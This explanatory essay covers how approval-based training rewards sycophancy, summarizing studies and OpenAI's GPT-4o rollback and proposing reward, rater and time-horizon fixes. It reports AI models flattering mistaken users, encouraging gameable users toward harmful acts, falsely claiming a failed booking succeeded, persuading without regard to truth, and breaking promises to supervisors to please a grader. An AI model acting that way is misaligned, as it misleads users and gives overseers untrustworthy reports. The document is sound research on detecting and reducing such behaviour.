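Chat services can easily find out whether a user liked a reply, because they have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but finding out what the user believes is much harder. A reward based on these ratings rewards an agent for modeling its users, since people approve of different things. A more accurate estimate of a user's mental state brings the agent more approval, but does not necessarily leave the user better off.

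### An agent that agrees with everyone

Suppose 70% of users hold a true belief about their problem and approve of an honest reply with probability 0.8. The other 30% are mistaken. They approve of a correction with probability 0.5, and of a reply that agrees with them with probability 0.8. An agent that is always honest earns an average reward of:

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.71$$

An agent that detects what each user believes and agrees with it earns:

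$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.80$$

The second agent misleads 30% of its users, yet training on approval favours it. An agent can easily agree with beliefs that users state outright, but users often only hint at them. An agent that notices half of the false beliefs, agrees with those and is otherwise honest receives a reward of 0.755, so each improvement in detection increases its reward. In this case, training on approval rewards the agent for inferring what users believe and using it to flatter them. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them.

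### What people's ratings favour

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that real ratings have this bias. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness, using 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. A statistical model predicted people's choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

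The researchers also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary sycophantic replies would probably score lower.

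Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealized version of the training, with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the final policy is:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is how strongly training favors replies with higher reward. Suppose the reward model in the invented case gives 0.8 for agreeing with a mistaken user and 0.5 for a correction. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.3\beta}$. A model that agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time before training would do so 53% of the time after training at $\beta = 5$ and 83% at $\beta = 10$. If the two scores were swapped, the same training would make agreement less common.

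To see which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score replies that either agreed with or corrected users who suggested a wrong answer. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. So the ratings behind these reward models favour honesty more often than flattery, but training can still amplify sycophancy on the many prompts where they don't.

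Ratings are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that it was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open checkpoints (saved stages of training) from five model families. The tendency to abandon an answer when the user objects was largely absent from pretrained models but present in every later checkpoint. Since the later stages include supervised fine-tuning, models may start to give way before preference training.

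### Targeting the users who can be manipulated

In the invented case, flattery works on every mistaken user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when it works on very few. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs. Most approved of sensible advice, but a few "gameable" users approved when the chatbot encouraged them to go ahead.

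Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and give the rest appropriate advice. It told them apart by clues in their background information. In the main experiment, this information included hints that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without such hints. Adapting to each kind of user in this way is good functional theory of mind by the earlier definition.

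In another setting similar to the server case, a user asks the agent to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the failure. Users tended to disapprove when the agent mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then tried to prevent such behaviour by mixing in standard safety data, but this did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations that looked harmful before the model trained on them. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests would often have missed the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the therapy model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training.

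All the users were simulated, and some of their reactions were extreme. The study therefore shows what a model can learn from this kind of reward, not how often models learn it in practice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

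OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

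The checks before release also relied partly on users' approval. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

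OpenAI's account is a preliminary assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. But user approval influenced both the training and the decision to release, so the release check shared a weakness with the training.

### Do people want more flattery?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all the chosen posts, forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models told 51% of these posters that they were not at fault.

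In an experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those with the sycophantic one came away 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) are more optimistic in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. An ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the direction a person was already leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. People seem to have learned from the advice and allowed for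 its bias.

When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, people found it less useful and enjoyed it less. This is compatible with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial ones with a non-sycophantic one. People may like flattery only up to a point, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models are already close to the preferred level. If so, training on approval would make a blunt model more flattering but would eventually stop rewarding further flattery. The GPT-4o update is a reason not to rely on this limit, since the first users seemed to like the update.

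Sycophancy has not clearly increased or decreased across recent models. Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend among 102 models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48 for three successive generations of Google's Gemini.

Measured sycophancy also depends on the kind being tested. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), recent models had a sycophancy rate of zero in 22 of 24 cases on simple tests, such as whether a model retracts an answer under pressure. But on a small sample of requests for personal advice, one of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, validated the user 80% of the time, compared with 30% for people. Developers may have trained away the easily recognised forms first. Studies are also hard to compare. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) note in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers measure sycophancy in five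 different ways and do not check whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

### Training a persuader

An agent can also earn approval by persuading the user to adopt its position. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained three-billion-parameter models to persuade listeners, played by language models, to accept a claim. Two modules help the persuader work out what the listener thinks. One has it list three likely objections, and the other estimates how much the listener agrees with each.

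The reward is the share of the remaining disagreement that an argument removes. If the listener's agreement rises from 0.25 to 0.50, the persuader earns 0.25 / 0.75 ≈ 0.33. The table shows the average rise in agreement, in percentage points, after each side has spoken three times. The persuaders in the first three rows are versions of Qwen2.5-3B, which trained only against Qwen2.5-7B:

| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B as listener | Llama 3.1 as listener | Phi-4 as listener | Average |
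|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 14.6 |
| ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 | 12.5 |

ToMAP's average is 39% higher than that of GPT-4o, a far larger model, but much of this advantage comes from its results with the listener it trained against. With Llama 3.1 as the listener, it did slightly worse than reinforcement learning alone, and with Phi-4 it was barely better than the untrained model.

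Adding information about the listener to the untrained model's prompt did not help: its score against Qwen2.5-7B went from 8.4 to 8.2. For the trained ToMAP model, the same kind of information raised the score from 14.5 to 19.2. Knowing the listener's attitudes mattered most. A version trained with only the list of objections scored 11.9, less than one trained with neither the objections nor the attitude estimates. Replacing the estimates with the listener's actual attitudes raised ToMAP's score only slightly, to 19.4.

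Han and colleagues warn that people could misuse such models to manipulate opinions or spread misinformation. They want users to know when an AI is trying to persuade them and to be able to opt out, and they promise a controlled release with guidelines. Their reward does not depend on whether the claim is true. Neither does MASP's reward for moving users towards a target that developers could set for the user's benefit or their own.

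### Learning what the grader wants

Often, someone or something other than the user scores a model's replies. Developers may use paid raters, a reward model or a set of tests, and a model that learns to predict these graders' scores could put the graders ahead of the user. When the grader rewards what the user wants, the model's ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal which one it puts first.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They took checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and trained copies of each on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other set reverses these roles.

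They then gave the copies a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needs the tool to finish. This is how often the copies broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what the grader supposedly rewarded. In a similar experiment, the documents described preferences about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints more often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become better at following whatever the documents described.

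The evidence comes from one training run without safety training, and mostly from short coding tasks, so it may not apply to the released o3. The grader in the documents is an automated program with no mental states, so predicting it is not theory of mind in the strict sense. Predicting human graders comes closer. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained on human feedback may be most sensitive to its graders in conversation, but they did not test this. An assistant with this tendency would treat the server request as a question about what its rater will think of the reply.

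### The same skill in correction and teaching

Detecting a false belief is just as necessary for helping someone as for flattering them. A teacher has to work out what a student has misunderstood, and someone supporting a friend in distress has to notice fears that the friend hasn't mentioned. Making agents worse at modelling users would therefore remove some flattery, but also a lot of useful help.

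Understanding the user can also help an agent win approval for honest answers. Claude 2's reward model nearly always rejected bare corrections but usually accepted ones that explained the error. In the invented case, suppose an agent understands why users are mistaken and explains it so well that they approve of the correction with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5. Its average reward rises from 0.71 to 0.77. Agreeing with everyone still earns 0.80, so training on approval would favour flattery until mistaken users approved of corrections as often as agreement.

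Some of ToMAP's techniques would also suit a teacher. It looked for common ground, conceded points and answered objections in advance more often than the untrained model did, and it relied less on emotional appeals. If it were rewarded for leaving the listener with true beliefs, the same modules could help correct misconceptions.

### Changing the reward, the rater or the time horizon

Developers can keep the agent's model of the user and change what the agent earns by using it. The numbers below extend the invented case, with each row changing one thing:

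| What changes | Assumption | Always honest | Agrees with every user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Users rate the reply immediately | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| The reward | Agreeing with a false belief costs 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| The rater | When users are mistaken, an informed outsider approves of corrections with probability 0.8 and of agreement with probability 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| The time horizon | Mistaken users rate later, and approve of corrections with probability 0.7 and of agreement with probability 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

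Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward by penalising agreement with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. In the invented case it is 0.3, the difference in approval between agreement and correction. They prove that this penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but have not tested it in training. It requires a program that can detect both agreement, explicit or implicit, and when the user is wrong. A penalty of 0.4 on all agreement would also halve the reward for agreeing with the 70% of users who are right.

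Raters other than the user might be less biased. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate replies to their own prompts reward agreement more, because they share the misconception in the prompt. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually knows nothing about a paid rater, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses. But in the study by Sharma and colleagues, raters who did not hold the misconceptions still sometimes preferred the sycophantic reply, especially on harder topics. Automated raters can also miss subtler manipulation, as the booking experiment showed.

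Changing the time horizon means asking for approval after the consequences are clear. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from a simulated customer. When the customer rated the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training but the real value of the purchases fell below zero, so customers would have been better off buying nothing. One assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. When the customer learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the conversation, satisfaction and real value both rose. The method also improved both in a study with human participants.

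It works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed, so exaggerating doesn't increase the reward. CollabLLM similarly uses a longer horizon, rewarding a reply for what follows it. OpenAI also blamed the time horizon in its first statement on the GPT-4o update, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

However, a longer horizon can give an agent more opportunity to shape what the user will approve of. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve. The user therefore needs to give the rating after seeing an outcome that the agent cannot explain away. In the server case, the user could rate the assistant after trying to connect. Such a rating is much harder to get for the personal conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, because someone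 whose chatbot talks them out of apologising may never find out what an apology would have achieved.
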